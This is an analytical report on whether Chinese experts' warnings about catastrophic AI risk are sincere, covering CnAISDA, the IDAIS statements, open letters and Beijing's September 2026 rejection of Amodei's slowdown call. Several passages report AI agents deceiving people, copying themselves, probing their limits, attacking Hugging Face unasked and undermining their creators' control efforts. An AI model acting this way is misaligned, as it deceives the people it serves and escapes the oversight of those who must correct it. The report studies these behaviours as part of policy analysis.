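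Speakers defend open-source AI in both Chinese and English. At the Beijing panel, Xue argued that people who intend to do evil will always find a way, whether or not a model is open. In February 2025 Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, made a related case in English. She was answering Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who fears that releasing powerful models openly could lead to catastrophe. Fu conceded that open models may be easier to misuse, but thought that their transparency made problems easier to find. China's leading companies release open models, so this position suits them, and it is hard to tell whether the speakers hold it for that reason.

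### A safety body with two names

Fu was writing to announce a new organisation, China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes that Britain and the United States had founded in late 2023. In English it is called the China AI Safety and Development Association, or CnAISDA. Its Chinese name, 中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络 ("China AI Development and Safety Research Network"), puts development before safety. Singer and colleagues think this difference may be a deliberate attempt to stress safety to foreigners while keeping development as the priority at home.

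The Chinese and English texts of a proposal that CnAISDA handed out at its launch in Paris in February 2025 differ in a similar way. In the Chinese text, countries are willing to cooperate on "AI development and safety governance" (人工智能发展和安全治理), while the English text has only "AI safety and governance". But both versions discuss AI systems that might pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity, so the organisation didn't reserve its most alarming language for English readers. It is unclear how many people in China saw the Chinese version, because CnAISDA distributed it in Paris and its website appears to be only in English.

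The founders spent more than a year finding a form the government could support. After Britain and the United States opened their AI safety institutes, several Chinese experts wanted China to have one too. At a Beijing conference in June 2024, Chinese panellists responded enthusiastically when the American physicist Max Tegmark raised the idea. The following month, the Party leadership called for an AI *anquan* supervision system, which some people took as encouragement. Rival groups in Beijing and Shanghai then set up institutions and websites, hoping to become the national institute.

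Fu had ties to the foreign ministry and ran a Tsinghua centre that had held talks on AI with American think tanks for years. Xue advised the State Council, and his institute co-hosted CnAISDA's launch. Yao was a prestigious scientist, and Xi had praised him in a public letter. All three had argued for AI safety before CnAISDA existed, and Fu had led work on a set of AI principles as early as 2019.

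The organisation they helped to build, CnAISDA, has no apparent power to test Chinese companies' models or restrict what they develop. It seemed to have no staff or budget of its own in mid-2025, when its British counterpart had more than 100 employees and about £50 million a year. Because it is a network of existing institutions, the government does not have to choose between Beijing and Shanghai. One member, a centre under the industry ministry, has little background in AI, and Singer and colleagues suggest it may be there to represent industrial development. CnAISDA's proposal makes the United Nations the main forum for discussing AI risk, as the Chinese government prefers.

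In return, the founders got a recognised position from which to warn about catastrophe. Singer and colleagues, who conducted dozens of interviews, believe that these experts are genuinely worried, while the government mainly wants a place in international discussions. If so, CnAISDA speaks for a government sponsor that shares only some of its founders' concern, and a foreign negotiator could easily mistake Yao's fears for the government's.

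By July 2025 the organisation had some standing in China. It ran "Development and Safety", the first main session on safety at the World AI Conference, where the planning official who praised Zhou's law confirmed that it had government support. At the same session, the head of the think tank CAICT warned that people could misuse AI to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

### How to read such statements

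Elmgren's rules for judging what Chinese experts say depend on whether the Party has taken a position. If it has, prudent people will generally not voice beliefs that conflict with that position, so their silence means little. Otherwise, the subjects an expert chooses to discuss give some indication of what they think, though less if their interest is recent or slight.

By these rules, Huang's concern looks fairly genuine because he has discussed the subject for a decade, although the academy he chairs has produced little safety research. Zhou took up safety later than Huang but has committed his laboratory's money and staff to it. Zheng's single slide is the weakest evidence of the three, but it may still matter more than the others' work because few scientists get to brief the Politburo.

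Elmgren gives weight to speeches made only to Chinese audiences, because anyone trying to fool foreigners would want foreigners to hear. As an invented example, suppose that a scientist who wants to mislead foreigners gives one warning in ten to a purely Chinese audience, while a scientist with no such aim gives eight in ten. Hearing of a warning given to a purely Chinese audience should then divide the odds of deception by eight. Such speeches would also do the deceivers some harm, since their main effect would be to make the Chinese public more worried about a technology that the government is promoting.

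This rule works best for older statements, because newsletters such as ChinaTalk and Concordia AI's now translate Chinese discussions into English within weeks, and prominent speakers presumably know that. Zhang Bo had less reason to expect foreign readers in 2022 than in 2026. Even so, someone who wanted to reach foreigners could write in English, as Fu did.

### What nobody says

In the remarks quoted here, none of these scientists or company staff says that China should slow its own AI development. Huang and Zeng signed the 2023 pause letter, but Huang has since argued for stronger defences instead. Zheng came closest when he said in Shanghai, without naming a country, that deploying AI faster might give a company or country a temporary strategic advantage but would probably weaken human oversight.

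They also don't warn that a Chinese company might cause the catastrophe. In *China's AI agents can lie and scheme*, Baptista and Chen (2026) found at least 20 studies since 2025 in which agents running on Chinese models deceived people, copied themselves or tested the limits placed on them. In one experiment, researchers at Chinese universities and a Chinese security company had agents compete for simulated contracts. Agents running on an Alibaba model made at least one false claim in 88 percent of sessions, and American models behaved similarly. Chinese scientists and company staff therefore have access to evidence of these behaviors. Yet in September 2026 Eric Xu, the rotating chairman of Huawei, told reporters that Chinese developers might need to advance further before they encountered incidents like those in America.

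No employee in the sample accuses an employer of recklessness. Baptista and Chen note that Chinese AI companies have not faced the same calls for a slowdown from whistleblowers and senior executives as American companies have. Nobody in the sample suggests that the Party-state might misuse a very powerful AI. Zhang Bo said in Beijing that governing people matters more than governing machines, but the people he named were researchers and users.

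## What do joint statements with foreign scientists show?

Since 2023 a small group of senior Chinese scientists has repeatedly joined foreign colleagues in warning that AI could threaten humanity's survival and in demanding limits on the companies that build it. Many of these limits go well beyond anything the Chinese government has proposed. The signatures show that scientists this senior can take such positions in public. Most of the signers are probably worried, but their signatures are much weaker evidence about other researchers and officials in China.

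### Two texts from the same week

In the same week of 2023, Chinese scientists and the Chinese government each endorsed a text on AI risk that they had agreed with foreigners. Experts from China, the United States, Britain and elsewhere met in October at Ditchley Park, England, for the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), and their joint statement came out on 31 October. The next day, governments met at Bletchley Park for the first AI Safety Summit, where China, 27 other countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration.

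People easily confuse the scientists' first dialogue with the summit at Bletchley. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, for example, places the dialogue at Bletchley. The official list of organisations at the summit, *AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), includes the Chinese Academy of Sciences, where Yi Zeng works, as well as Alibaba and Tencent. It doesn't include Tsinghua, where Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang work.

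The table compares the scientists' text, from CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), with *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023). CHAI, a research group at the University of California, Berkeley, helped to organise the dialogue.

| Subject | Scientists' statement | Bletchley Declaration |
|---|---|---|
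| Worst outcome | "existential risk to humanity in the coming decades" | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" |
| Loss of control | AI may "escape human control altogether" | "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" |
| Registration | Compulsory above a set level of capability, including for open-source copies | None, though countries may classify risks to suit their circumstances |
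| Outside checks | Independent audits, and risk assessments shared with the authorities | Encourages "context-appropriate transparency" |
| Shutdown | Immediate termination of any system that crosses a red line, with all its copies | No shutdown rule |
| Burden of proof | Developers must satisfy regulators before deployment and, for the most advanced models, during training | Developers have a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety |
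| Money | At least a third of developers' AI research spending goes on safety | No figure |
| Competition | Governments should "rein in reckless competition" | Governments should consider a "pro-innovation" approach |

The scientists' text is stronger on every point, but the gap between experts and government is just as large for the United States and Britain as for China. Those two countries signed the same Declaration, and American and British experts signed the same scientists' statement. The gap therefore does not show that Chinese scientists wanted much more than their government would allow. A text that 28 countries must accept will usually be milder than one that 19 like-minded people write, whatever political system some of them live under.

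Four people who depend heavily on the state's goodwill signed a text that went far beyond the government's position, and nobody has reported that any of them suffered for it. Yao has signed every IDAIS statement since.

Some of the demands carried little political risk for Chinese signers. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #4* notes that China already required companies to register algorithms and pass security reviews, although these rules did not focus on the dangers of the most advanced models. A Chinese scientist who asked for registration and audits was therefore asking the state to extend what it already did. The budget demand was riskier, because it would have taken money from the AI development that the government was promoting.

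The signers also didn't tone the statement down for Chinese readers. The English version says that AI "may" pose an existential risk, while the Chinese version says that it will (将对全人类构成生存性风险). In the English version, developers should demonstrate "to regulators' satisfaction" that their systems won't cross red lines, while in the Chinese they must prove it to win regulators' approval, which sounds more like a licence. These differences may come from careless translation. The 2026 IDAIS statement has "trillions of dollars and millions of lives" at stake in English, but hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives in Chinese. Still, nervous signers would have wanted a milder Chinese version.

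At the summit itself, remarks by Wu Zhaohui, a vice-minister of science and technology, closely followed Xi's new Global AI Governance Initiative. According to Concordia AI, he asked for AI to remain under human control and for developing countries to have more say.

In the same season, Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang, Xue Lan and the political scientist Gao Qiqi co-wrote "Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress" with 20 others. It warned of "the marginalization or even extinction of humanity" and called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. Xue and Gao went further than the government did while sitting on the science ministry's expert committee on AI governance.

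### The five IDAIS statements

IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world* lists the signatories for the first four meetings. Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) confirms two Chinese signatories for the fifth. The counts below exclude Chinese researchers who work abroad.

| Meeting | Signers based in China | Risk named | Main demands | Addressed to |
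|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford, October 2023 | 4: Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang, Yi Zeng, Zhang Hongjiang | Misuse, and AI that escapes human control | Registration, audits, shutdown rules, a third of research spending | Governments and developers |
| Beijing, March 2024 | 13, including Fu Ying, Xue Lan, Huang Tiejun and the chief executive of Zhipu | "Catastrophic or even existential risks" | No AI that can copy or improve itself autonomously, seek power, deceive its makers, or help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks | Developers and governments |
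| Venice, September 2024 | At least 11, including Yao, Fu, Xue, Zeng and Zhipu's chief scientist | Loss of control or malicious use | Emergency agreements, safety guarantees, money for research and verification | States, developers and funders |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | 15, including Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang, Fu, Xue and two staff of the think tank CAICT | AI that deceives people and undermines their control | Safety tests before and after release, red lines that an international body can verify, safer designs | Developers and the international community |
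| London, April 2026 | At least 2: Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang | Cyberattacks and biological attacks by non-state groups | Testing, delayed release, restricted access, screening of orders for synthetic DNA | States, especially the US and China, and developers |

Ya-Qin Zhang helped to convene the Venice meeting, but published lists differ on whether he signed its statement.

The Beijing statement is the most demanding. Its signers wanted to ban the development of AI that can improve itself autonomously. They included Peng Zhang, the chief executive of Zhipu, and Li Hang, the head of research at ByteDance. Taken literally, the ban would have restricted their own companies, and the statement comes closer to calling for a slowdown than most of what Chinese scientists and company staff say on their own. Signers who meant it should find the 2026 safety framework's remarks on self-improving AI alarming,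 though they could reply that AI which still needs human help isn't improving itself autonomously.

In Venice the signers warned that loss of control or malicious use could bring "catastrophic outcomes for all of humanity", as Futurism quotes the text. They also called AI safety a "global public good", a phrase that had already appeared in the English version of the Oxford statement. By September 2025 the phrase had become a diplomatic position. Dong (2025), in *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?*, an article for the state-run China Daily, presents it as China's answer to Western ideas about AI risk and argues that countries now compete to define the danger. On that view, a Chinese scientist who signs a statement on AI safety as a global public good is also helping China compete, intentionally or not.

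The Shanghai statement dealt mainly with loss of control. According to it, some systems already show "the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts". That was a stronger claim about existing AI than Chinese official texts made at the time. Concordia AI reports that the signing took place on the sidelines of the World AI Conference, the government's main showcase for the industry.

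### A move to safer subjects in London

The joint statements' emphasis on loss of control was as strong in Shanghai in 2025 as at any earlier meeting, then nearly disappeared in London nine months later. If signers had been retreating to subjects that both governments accept, that emphasis should have declined steadily. Beijing and Washington can agree fairly easily on one such subject, keeping AI from helping terrorists. Xi's 2023 initiative already proposed cooperation against misuse by terrorists and organised criminals.

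Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) reproduces the London statement in both languages. Almost all of it concerns cyberattacks and biological weapons. Loss of control comes up in the last paragraph as one of the "broader set of risks ahead".

The statement also covers only attackers outside government. Its English footnote defines them as individuals, criminal groups and other non-governmental entities. The Chinese footnote defines them as people who act without a government's authorisation, which more clearly excludes hackers working on a state's orders. Neither government would welcome a text about its own hackers, so this limit probably made the statement easier to sign and to publicise.

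There is a good non-political reason for the change. According to the statement, by April 2026 AI could find and exploit weaknesses in every major operating system and browser, and within a year small groups would gain some of the abilities of state hackers. Scientists in any country might put that threat first. The locations also count against the idea that Chinese hosts softened the texts. If they had, the Beijing and Shanghai statements should be the mildest on loss of control, but the mildest is the one that scientists wrote at the Royal Society in London.

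One of the London demands that Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang endorsed could hold back Chinese companies more than those American rivals that keep their models private. The signers want governments and developers to agree, in a legal compact, on levels of hacking ability that would trigger testing and delayed release. They consider delay particularly important for open-weight models, which cannot be recalled once people have downloaded them. China's leading companies release many of their models this way. Companies could still develop models during a delay.

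Tsinghua publicized the statement. Its Institute for AI Industry Research, which Zhang founded, published the full text in May, and the institute Yao leads reported on the signing in June. A state university would probably not do this if it expected trouble.

### Open letters

IDAIS invites its participants, and they negotiate the text. With an open letter, an organisation, usually American, sets the wording, and anyone can decide alone whether to sign. A Chinese signer of an open letter has no Chinese host to provide political protection and cannot remove a sentence that could cause trouble.

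The pause letter of March 2023 was the first of the three main letters. Huang Tiejun signed it, and MIRI lists Yi Zeng as another signer.

The one-sentence statement on extinction came two months later. Besides the three Chinese researchers whom TechNode named, the Center for AI Safety's list of signatories includes Jianyi Zhang of the Beijing Electronic Science and Technology Institute, Hengjin Cai of Wuhan University and Brian Tse, the head of Concordia AI. A research director at the Chinese company SenseTime and a research scientist at ByteDance also signed.

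The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed that statement. The several hundred names shown first on the page include no head of a Chinese AI developer. Yao's name isn't among them either, yet five months later he signed the Oxford statement, which warns of existential risk. Someone's absence from one list is therefore weak evidence that they disagree with the statement.

The *Statement on Superintelligence* of October 2025 had 71,390 signatures at a later count on its website, including 5,000 from a parallel petition. Besides Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, the signers include a "Peng Zhang", whom the Future of Life Institute's newsletter *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence* lists among executives of AI companies without naming his employer. He is probably Zhipu's chief executive, who has the same name and had signed the Beijing red lines, but the newsletter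 alone doesn't prove it.

Signers can read this statement as fairly mild. The organiser's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), quotes Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist, as saying that it is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" and merely requires adequate safety measures. According to the release, the leading signers want controllable AI tools "rather than slowing down AI development". But it also quotes Max Tegmark, who runs the organising institute, as saying that experts want to ban superintelligence.

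A Chinese professor who came under pressure could use Russell's interpretation to argue that the statement fits the formula of coordinating development and security. The condition that the public must support superintelligence would be harder to explain, because the Chinese public has no independent way to refuse it.

### Who did not sign

Nobody listed as working for DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu, Huawei or Moonshot signed any of the first four IDAIS statements. The company signers came from Zhipu, ByteDance, the model developer StepFun, the security company RealAI and the software company AsiaInfo.

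China's biggest companies may not have stayed away out of caution, since the leading foreign laboratories are mostly missing from the four statements too. Sam Bowman of Anthropic signed in Venice and Shanghai, but the lists contain no current employee of OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Zhipu's chief executive signed in Beijing, while no head of a leading American laboratory has signed any of the four. DeepSeek's absence therefore doesn't need an explanation specific to China. The extinction statement is better evidence of a difference between the countries, because the American chief executives signed it.

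Zhou Bowen's absence from the published list of signatories is more puzzling, because he attended the 2025 meeting and his Shanghai AI Laboratory helped to host it. Two of the laboratory's scientists, Lu Chaochao and Fu Jie, are on the list. Zhou may have disagreed with the text, or thought that the director of a state-backed laboratory shouldn't sign it, or the website may have left him out by mistake. If the list is correct, people could attend without signing, which makes the other signatures slightly more informative.

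Yi Zeng signed the first three statements but isn't on the Shanghai list. In 2025 he issued a separate joint statement with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge, who did sign in Shanghai. They released it at a conference of a Belt and Road science alliance, part of China's programme of ties with developing countries. The statement, *The Role and Mission of Researchers in AI Development and Governance* from the International Research Network on AI Development and Governance, is much gentler and refers to AI that "serves the flourishing of humanity and the ecosystem". Judging by his remarks about superintelligence in April 2026, Zeng has not become less worried, so the occasion seems to have determined the wording.

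### The talks between China and Europe

A Track II dialogue is a meeting of scholars, former officials or company staff who don't formally represent their governments. Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), which Fu Ying used to run, held four of these in 2024 and 2025 with the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a Swiss mediation organisation. The hosts published a short account in April 2026, CISS's *China–Europe Track II Dialogue on the Impact of Artificial Intelligence*.

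In one exercise, participants considered what would happen if a military AI system misidentified a civilian ship and the incident escalated. In another, they discussed who would be responsible for the unintended effects of an AI weapon on a battlefield. They proposed that countries begin with technical problems such as bias and unreliability, and exchange information quickly after an incident.

The summary doesn't mention extinction or AI that escapes human control. It recommends slowing down only "AI-assisted decision-making", to give commanders time to think.

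The participants are anonymous in the summary, while the IDAIS signers gave their names. The two texts aren't really comparable, so checking whether the anonymous one is bolder isn't a good test of whether fear of being identified is the main thing that keeps Chinese experts from talking about extinction. The hosts chose international security as the subject, the Europeans accepted it, and a summary that both sides have to approve is likely to leave out whatever either side dislikes. CISS also does research for China's foreign, science and finance ministries, and the participants wanted defence and foreign-policy officials to attend future meetings as observers. People writing with those readers in mind will stick to problems that officials already recognise.

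### What a signature proves about the signer

Signing is easier when officials approve. IDAIS reports that senior Chinese officials met the scientists in Beijing in 2024 and were enthusiastic about the red lines. The organisers have an interest in saying so, but Digital Watch also took the officials' attendance as a sign of tacit government support. In Kuran's terms, signing with official approval may have improved a person's reputation. The signers also met officials, executives and famous foreign colleagues.

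Fu, Xue and Yao signed both 2024 statements, and in February 2025 they launched CnAISDA, China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) attributes CnAISDA to years of "strategic positioning" by a few policy entrepreneurs, and its account of how the body came about includes Chinese participation in the Bletchley summit and the extinction statement. People can be both ambitious and worried, but the signatories' ambition makes their signatures somewhat weaker evidence of worry.

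Signing a statement also doesn't show that the signer believes every sentence in it. Zhang Hongjiang signed the Oxford demand for a third of research spending, but suggested much less when he spoke in Beijing five months later. He may have thought a third was unrealistic all along, or he may have asked only for what he thought Chinese listeners would accept.

Signatures don't bind the signers' employers either. Two of the Shanghai signers, Wei Kai and Hu Naying, work at CAICT, which gave loss of control its medium-low rating only four months later. The positions are compatible, since a model that cheats in a test today is a long way from a machine that takes over. But a foreign negotiator would have been wrong to read the signatures as CAICT's opinion.

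The evidence of sincerity is strongest for Yao. He has signed all five IDAIS statements and the call to prohibit superintelligence, co-written an article about extinction, and given similar warnings in China. He was already famous, and Fortune (2024) describes him as the mentor of some of the country's most successful technology entrepreneurs, so he had little need for the attention, and it would be odd if he didn't mean what he signed. Someone who signed once, at a meeting that officials had welcomed, is more likely to have been insincere or merely polite.

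### What it proves about colleagues

The first four IDAIS lists contain 43 signatures from only 25 people based in China. Six of those people (Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang, Zeng, Zhang Hongjiang, Fu and Xue) account for 19 of the signatures.

The 25 signers' opinions also aren't all independent. In Shanghai the signers included Xu Wei and He Tianxing, who both work at two institutes that Yao leads. Three of the 13 signers in Beijing held senior posts at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. A young professor whose dean has just signed a warning about AI may find it harder to refuse than to agree. Social pressure could then lead people to express worry they don't feel, even without the Party's involvement.

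The organisers also did not pick names at random. Suppose China has 1,000 senior AI experts and a meeting has room for 15. The organisers could fill every place with someone who privately fears a catastrophe whether 30 of the 1,000 do or 600 do, and the list would look the same. The increase from four Chinese signers in Oxford to 15 in Shanghai may therefore reflect only a larger guest list and a meeting closer to home.

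Open letters are a better guide in this respect, because nobody needs an invitation to sign. The Center for AI Safety wanted its statement to create "common knowledge" of how many experts were worried, which in Kuran's model should encourage others to speak. If many Chinese experts had been waiting for others to speak first, they should have been encouraged when Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang signed the superintelligence statement. No report has described a wave of Chinese signatures after October 2025. Either few colleagues shared the two men's view, or those who did thought signing was safe for a Turing Award winner and a former president of Baidu but not for themselves.

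## How did China respond to the calls for a slowdown in September 2026?

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on AI companies to slow down. Within two days a state newspaper and China's foreign ministry rebuked him, and China's minister of state security published a list of AI's dangers. Chinese officials were alarmed about AI but showed no interest in building it more slowly. It is hard to tell how much of the rebuke was about slowing down, because Amodei also wanted the United States to hold China back.

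### 12 September: Amodei's essay

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. OpenAI's agents had also attacked Hugging Face without being asked to. He feared that in 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He had thought the pause that others proposed in 2023 made little sense, because researchers could not learn much about these dangers from the weaker models of the time. Now he believed that an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the risk.

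Amodei's plan begins with outside evaluators working inside each leading company. Anthropic promised to accept them whatever its rivals did. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Amodei said the steps need not come strictly in this order, and he didn't ask companies to stop training models.

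Amodei also wanted to keep China behind. He wrote that a Chinese lead in AI would be a "grave danger" to the United States and the world, according to *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) quotes his request that Washington "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China". He wanted a crackdown on smuggling and on remote access to data centres outside China. If governments and companies carried out his measures well, he expected them to "slow China's progress enough to widen America's lead significantly" over the next three to five years. People's Daily Online, a Chinese state outlet, carried that line in *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), a reprinted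 Global Times report.

Amodei accepted that a worldwide slowdown would need China's cooperation. But a Chinese official could reasonably read the essay as a request that China fall further behind before negotiating.

### 13 September: the "Cold War script"

The Global Times answered the next day with a short commentary, which Beijing's city newspaper, 北京日报, reposted as *瞄准中国AI！美国“科技右翼”端出冷战剧本* (2026). It called the essay a "Cold War script" (冷战剧本), or a "Cold War playbook" in The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026). As the commentary described the plan, America would first cut off China's supplies to widen the gap, then seek talks on a joint slowdown, with conditions attached.

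The commentary acknowledged that rapid progress in AI had brought safety risks and a danger of losing control (技术失控危机), and called this a problem for all humanity. But it argued that cutting China out of the global industry would make loss of control more likely and "controlling the pace" meaningless. This is an argument against slowing down without China, but it gives no reason why the two countries shouldn't slow down together on equal terms.

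Xi was at a summit of the BRICS countries that weekend, where he offered to share China's AI models with the rest of the world. Caixin, a Chinese business magazine, reported that he made five proposals there, one of them about open-source AI that everyone can use. Amodei, by contrast, wanted to stop Chinese companies from copying American models.

### The security minister's six risks

Also on 13 September, the internet regulator's magazine, China Cyberspace, published an essay by Chen Yixin, who runs the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency. Chen's essay lists six risks. They overlap only partly with the dangers that worry Amodei:

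| Chen's risk | What he describes | Nearest point in Amodei's essay |
|---|---|---|
| Political security | Hostile forces use deepfakes, AI-written posts and fake accounts to spread rumours and stir up conflict | Not among the main risks he lists |
| Cyberattacks | AI finds software flaws and helps to write attack tools, so attackers need less skill and money | He also lists cyberattacks |
| Spying and leaks | Foreign agencies gather data with AI, and Chinese users give sensitive data to foreign AI products | He wants to protect American models from theft |
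| Technological monopoly | Some countries restrict technology in the name of national security | He proposes such restrictions |
| Social governance | Biased algorithms, misuse of personal data, unclear responsibility, outdated laws | He fears serious economic disruption |
| Warfare | AI moves from a supporting role to a key one on the battlefield | He fears a Chinese lead in AI |

Chen's list of six risks omits AI-assisted bioterrorism and loss of control, which Amodei puts first among his risks. Chen counts the chip controls that Amodei recommends as one of the dangers.

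Chen may have left out loss of control because it isn't a spy agency's job. Other parts of the government were discussing it that month. Concordia AI's newsletter reported on 10 September that China's AI regulator had flagged loss of control and biological risks, and the new safety framework covers self-improving AI. Chen's list is therefore better evidence of his ministry's concerns than of the whole leadership's.

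He probably wasn't answering Amodei. His figures run to June 2026, when more than 500 million people in China had used AI products. He names Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber as examples of recent American models with hacking abilities, but not GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in early September. He probably finished the essay well before the weekend. InternetUA, a Ukrainian news site, also saw no sign that the timing was coordinated.

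China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reports that Chen wants to deal with the risks through closer coordination between departments, stronger security reviews, a platform for monitoring AI and giving early warnings, and faster progress on AI laws. He also wants more research on chips and software. In the opening of the essay, innovation is the "primary driving force" and security the "baseline requirement" (translated by Cowhig in *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*, 2026).

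*Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) reports Chen's warning alongside the rejection of Amodei's plan. The two are largely consistent, because most of Chen's dangers come from foreign governments, spies and hackers who use AI against China, and slowing down would make China worse at defending itself against them. An official alarmed by these threats has good reason to speed up. Loss of control is different, because an AI system built in Hangzhou could escape its makers as easily as one built in San Francisco.

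### 14 September: what was the foreign ministry rejecting?

On Monday Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, told a regular press briefing that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, and that all parties should promote the open and inclusive development of AI. News organisations largely agree on his words but disagree on what he was responding to. The earliest Chinese account cited here is Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026), and the latest is Global Times' *US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown actually pose real risks* (2026).

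| Account | What Guo was responding to |
|---|---|
| Xinhua, 14 September | Calls by the heads of leading laboratories to slow AI development |
| Associated Press, in ABC News, 14 September | Amodei's call for the United States to curb China's AI |
| Qi, in the Global Times, 16 September | The "slow down" narrative |
| Global Times, 18 September | Amodei's argument that a Chinese advantage in AI would threaten American security |

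It is unclear from the quoted words what Guo was criticizing. "Fear-mongering" could mean frightening people about AI or frightening Americans about China, and "confrontation" fits the chip controls better than it fits a slowdown. Guo mentioned neither the pace of development nor chips. If the last account is right, the journalist asked him about the supposed Chinese threat, and he may not have been talking about a slowdown.

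Xinhua's report left out the chip controls. Anyone who read only that report would conclude that American executives had asked for caution and China had called it fear-mongering. Xinhua's version matters more than the exact question to a Chinese scientist deciding what is safe to say, because Xinhua is the state news agency and its report shows how officials are content for the exchange to be understood.

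China's foreign ministry is the only ministry that clearly responded to Amodei. Stan wrote that the commerce ministry had called the essay further proof that America was pursuing "technological hegemony in AI", but according to the Associated Press, the ministry was responding to an American accusation from the previous week that Chinese companies were extracting abilities from American models.

### Caution or containment?

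Amodei tied a slowdown to chip controls, so a Chinese official might have rejected the whole essay because of the controls. Other proposals to slow AI down did not include chip controls, so Chinese reactions to them help show whether the objection was to the controls or to the slowdown itself.

On 4 June Anthropic published a report warning that AI might be able to design and train its own successors within two years. It proposed that leading laboratories in several countries slow down or pause together, provided each could check that the others were complying. *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), from Fudan University in Shanghai, says the proposal came without any chip controls and implied that China would have to take part.

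They dismissed it anyway. They doubted Anthropic's motives because it had filed for a stock-market listing three days before the report and released two new models five days after it. They also thought a pause would be very hard to enforce, because a company can train a model unseen in a private data centre, whereas inspectors can count missile silos. AI would go through several generations before negotiators agreed on terms. Any agreement between the largest companies would also leave out thousands of start-ups, university laboratories and open-source developers.

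These are ordinary objections, and the Fudan researchers quote several Americans who share them. So some Chinese scholars rejected a slowdown on its merits, or at least published reasons for doing so, when nobody was asking China to give up chips. The Fudan researchers also distrusted Anthropic, noting a report that the company had sent engineers to help an American intelligence agency plan offensive cyber operations. Leaving out the chip controls would not have removed that suspicion.

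In July, after the Hugging Face attack, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to help pace the industry. Hajdari (2026), in *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit*, saw no sign that Beijing wanted to slow down. China was then launching an international AI organisation in Shanghai with 29 founding members, and Xi was urging other countries to seize the "historic opportunity" of open-source AI.

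By contrast, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang signed the October 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence*, although it asked for something more drastic than Amodei did. The statement did not include chip controls or come from an AI company. At least two eminent Chinese scientists could therefore publicly accept a conditional ban when it did not come with a plan to keep China behind.

Containment probably explains why the September response was so angry and quick, but not why the Chinese government showed no interest in slowing down, since it had shown none in July either. Lizzi Lee, of the Asia Society, told the Associated Press that from Beijing's perspective the obvious question was what cooperation on safety would look like if America also restricted China's computing power. Amodei could have proposed relaxing the controls in return for a joint slowdown, but he wanted them to stay, so nobody found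 out whether China would have been interested.

### What Chinese experts said

Over the following week the Global Times quoted at least ten Chinese experts on the slowdown, none of whom backed it. Xiang Ligang, a telecoms commentator, said it was contradictory to ask China for cooperation while trying to widen America's lead. Ma Jihua, another telecoms expert, said of AI companies that "they all want others to slow down while they keep running". Zhang Xiaorong, who directs a technology research institute in Beijing, said American companies were trying to turn a short-term lead into permanent barriers for everyone else. He added that the call for a slowdown suited Anthropic's planned share sale, because slower growth could now look responsible.

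Much of this was familiar from the American debate. The same articles cite David Sacks, a former White House official, who called the proposal "a regulatory capture", and The Wall Street Journal, which noted that Anthropic had not slowed its own work. A Chinese analyst could sincerely agree with Sacks. But readers can't tell from the ten opinions how common that view is in China, because the newspaper chose whom to quote. Several of the ten people quoted work on telecoms, trade or economics. Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang and Yi Zeng, the scientists best known for warning about extinction, are not among them.

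One of the ten, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University, had written about AI's "existential risks" in 2025. She told the Global Times that Amodei's remarks about China had several motives, including commercial ones, and that he wanted to protect Anthropic from cheaper Chinese open-source models. Her quoted comments don't address whether AI is dangerous or whether its development should slow down, so they don't show what she privately thinks about either question.

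Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher in Shenzhen who used to work with Amodei, came closest to judging the warnings separately from the people making them. He said that technology companies have strong short-term incentives to make AI sound more dangerous than it is, but he also warned that people should take the long-term risks seriously.

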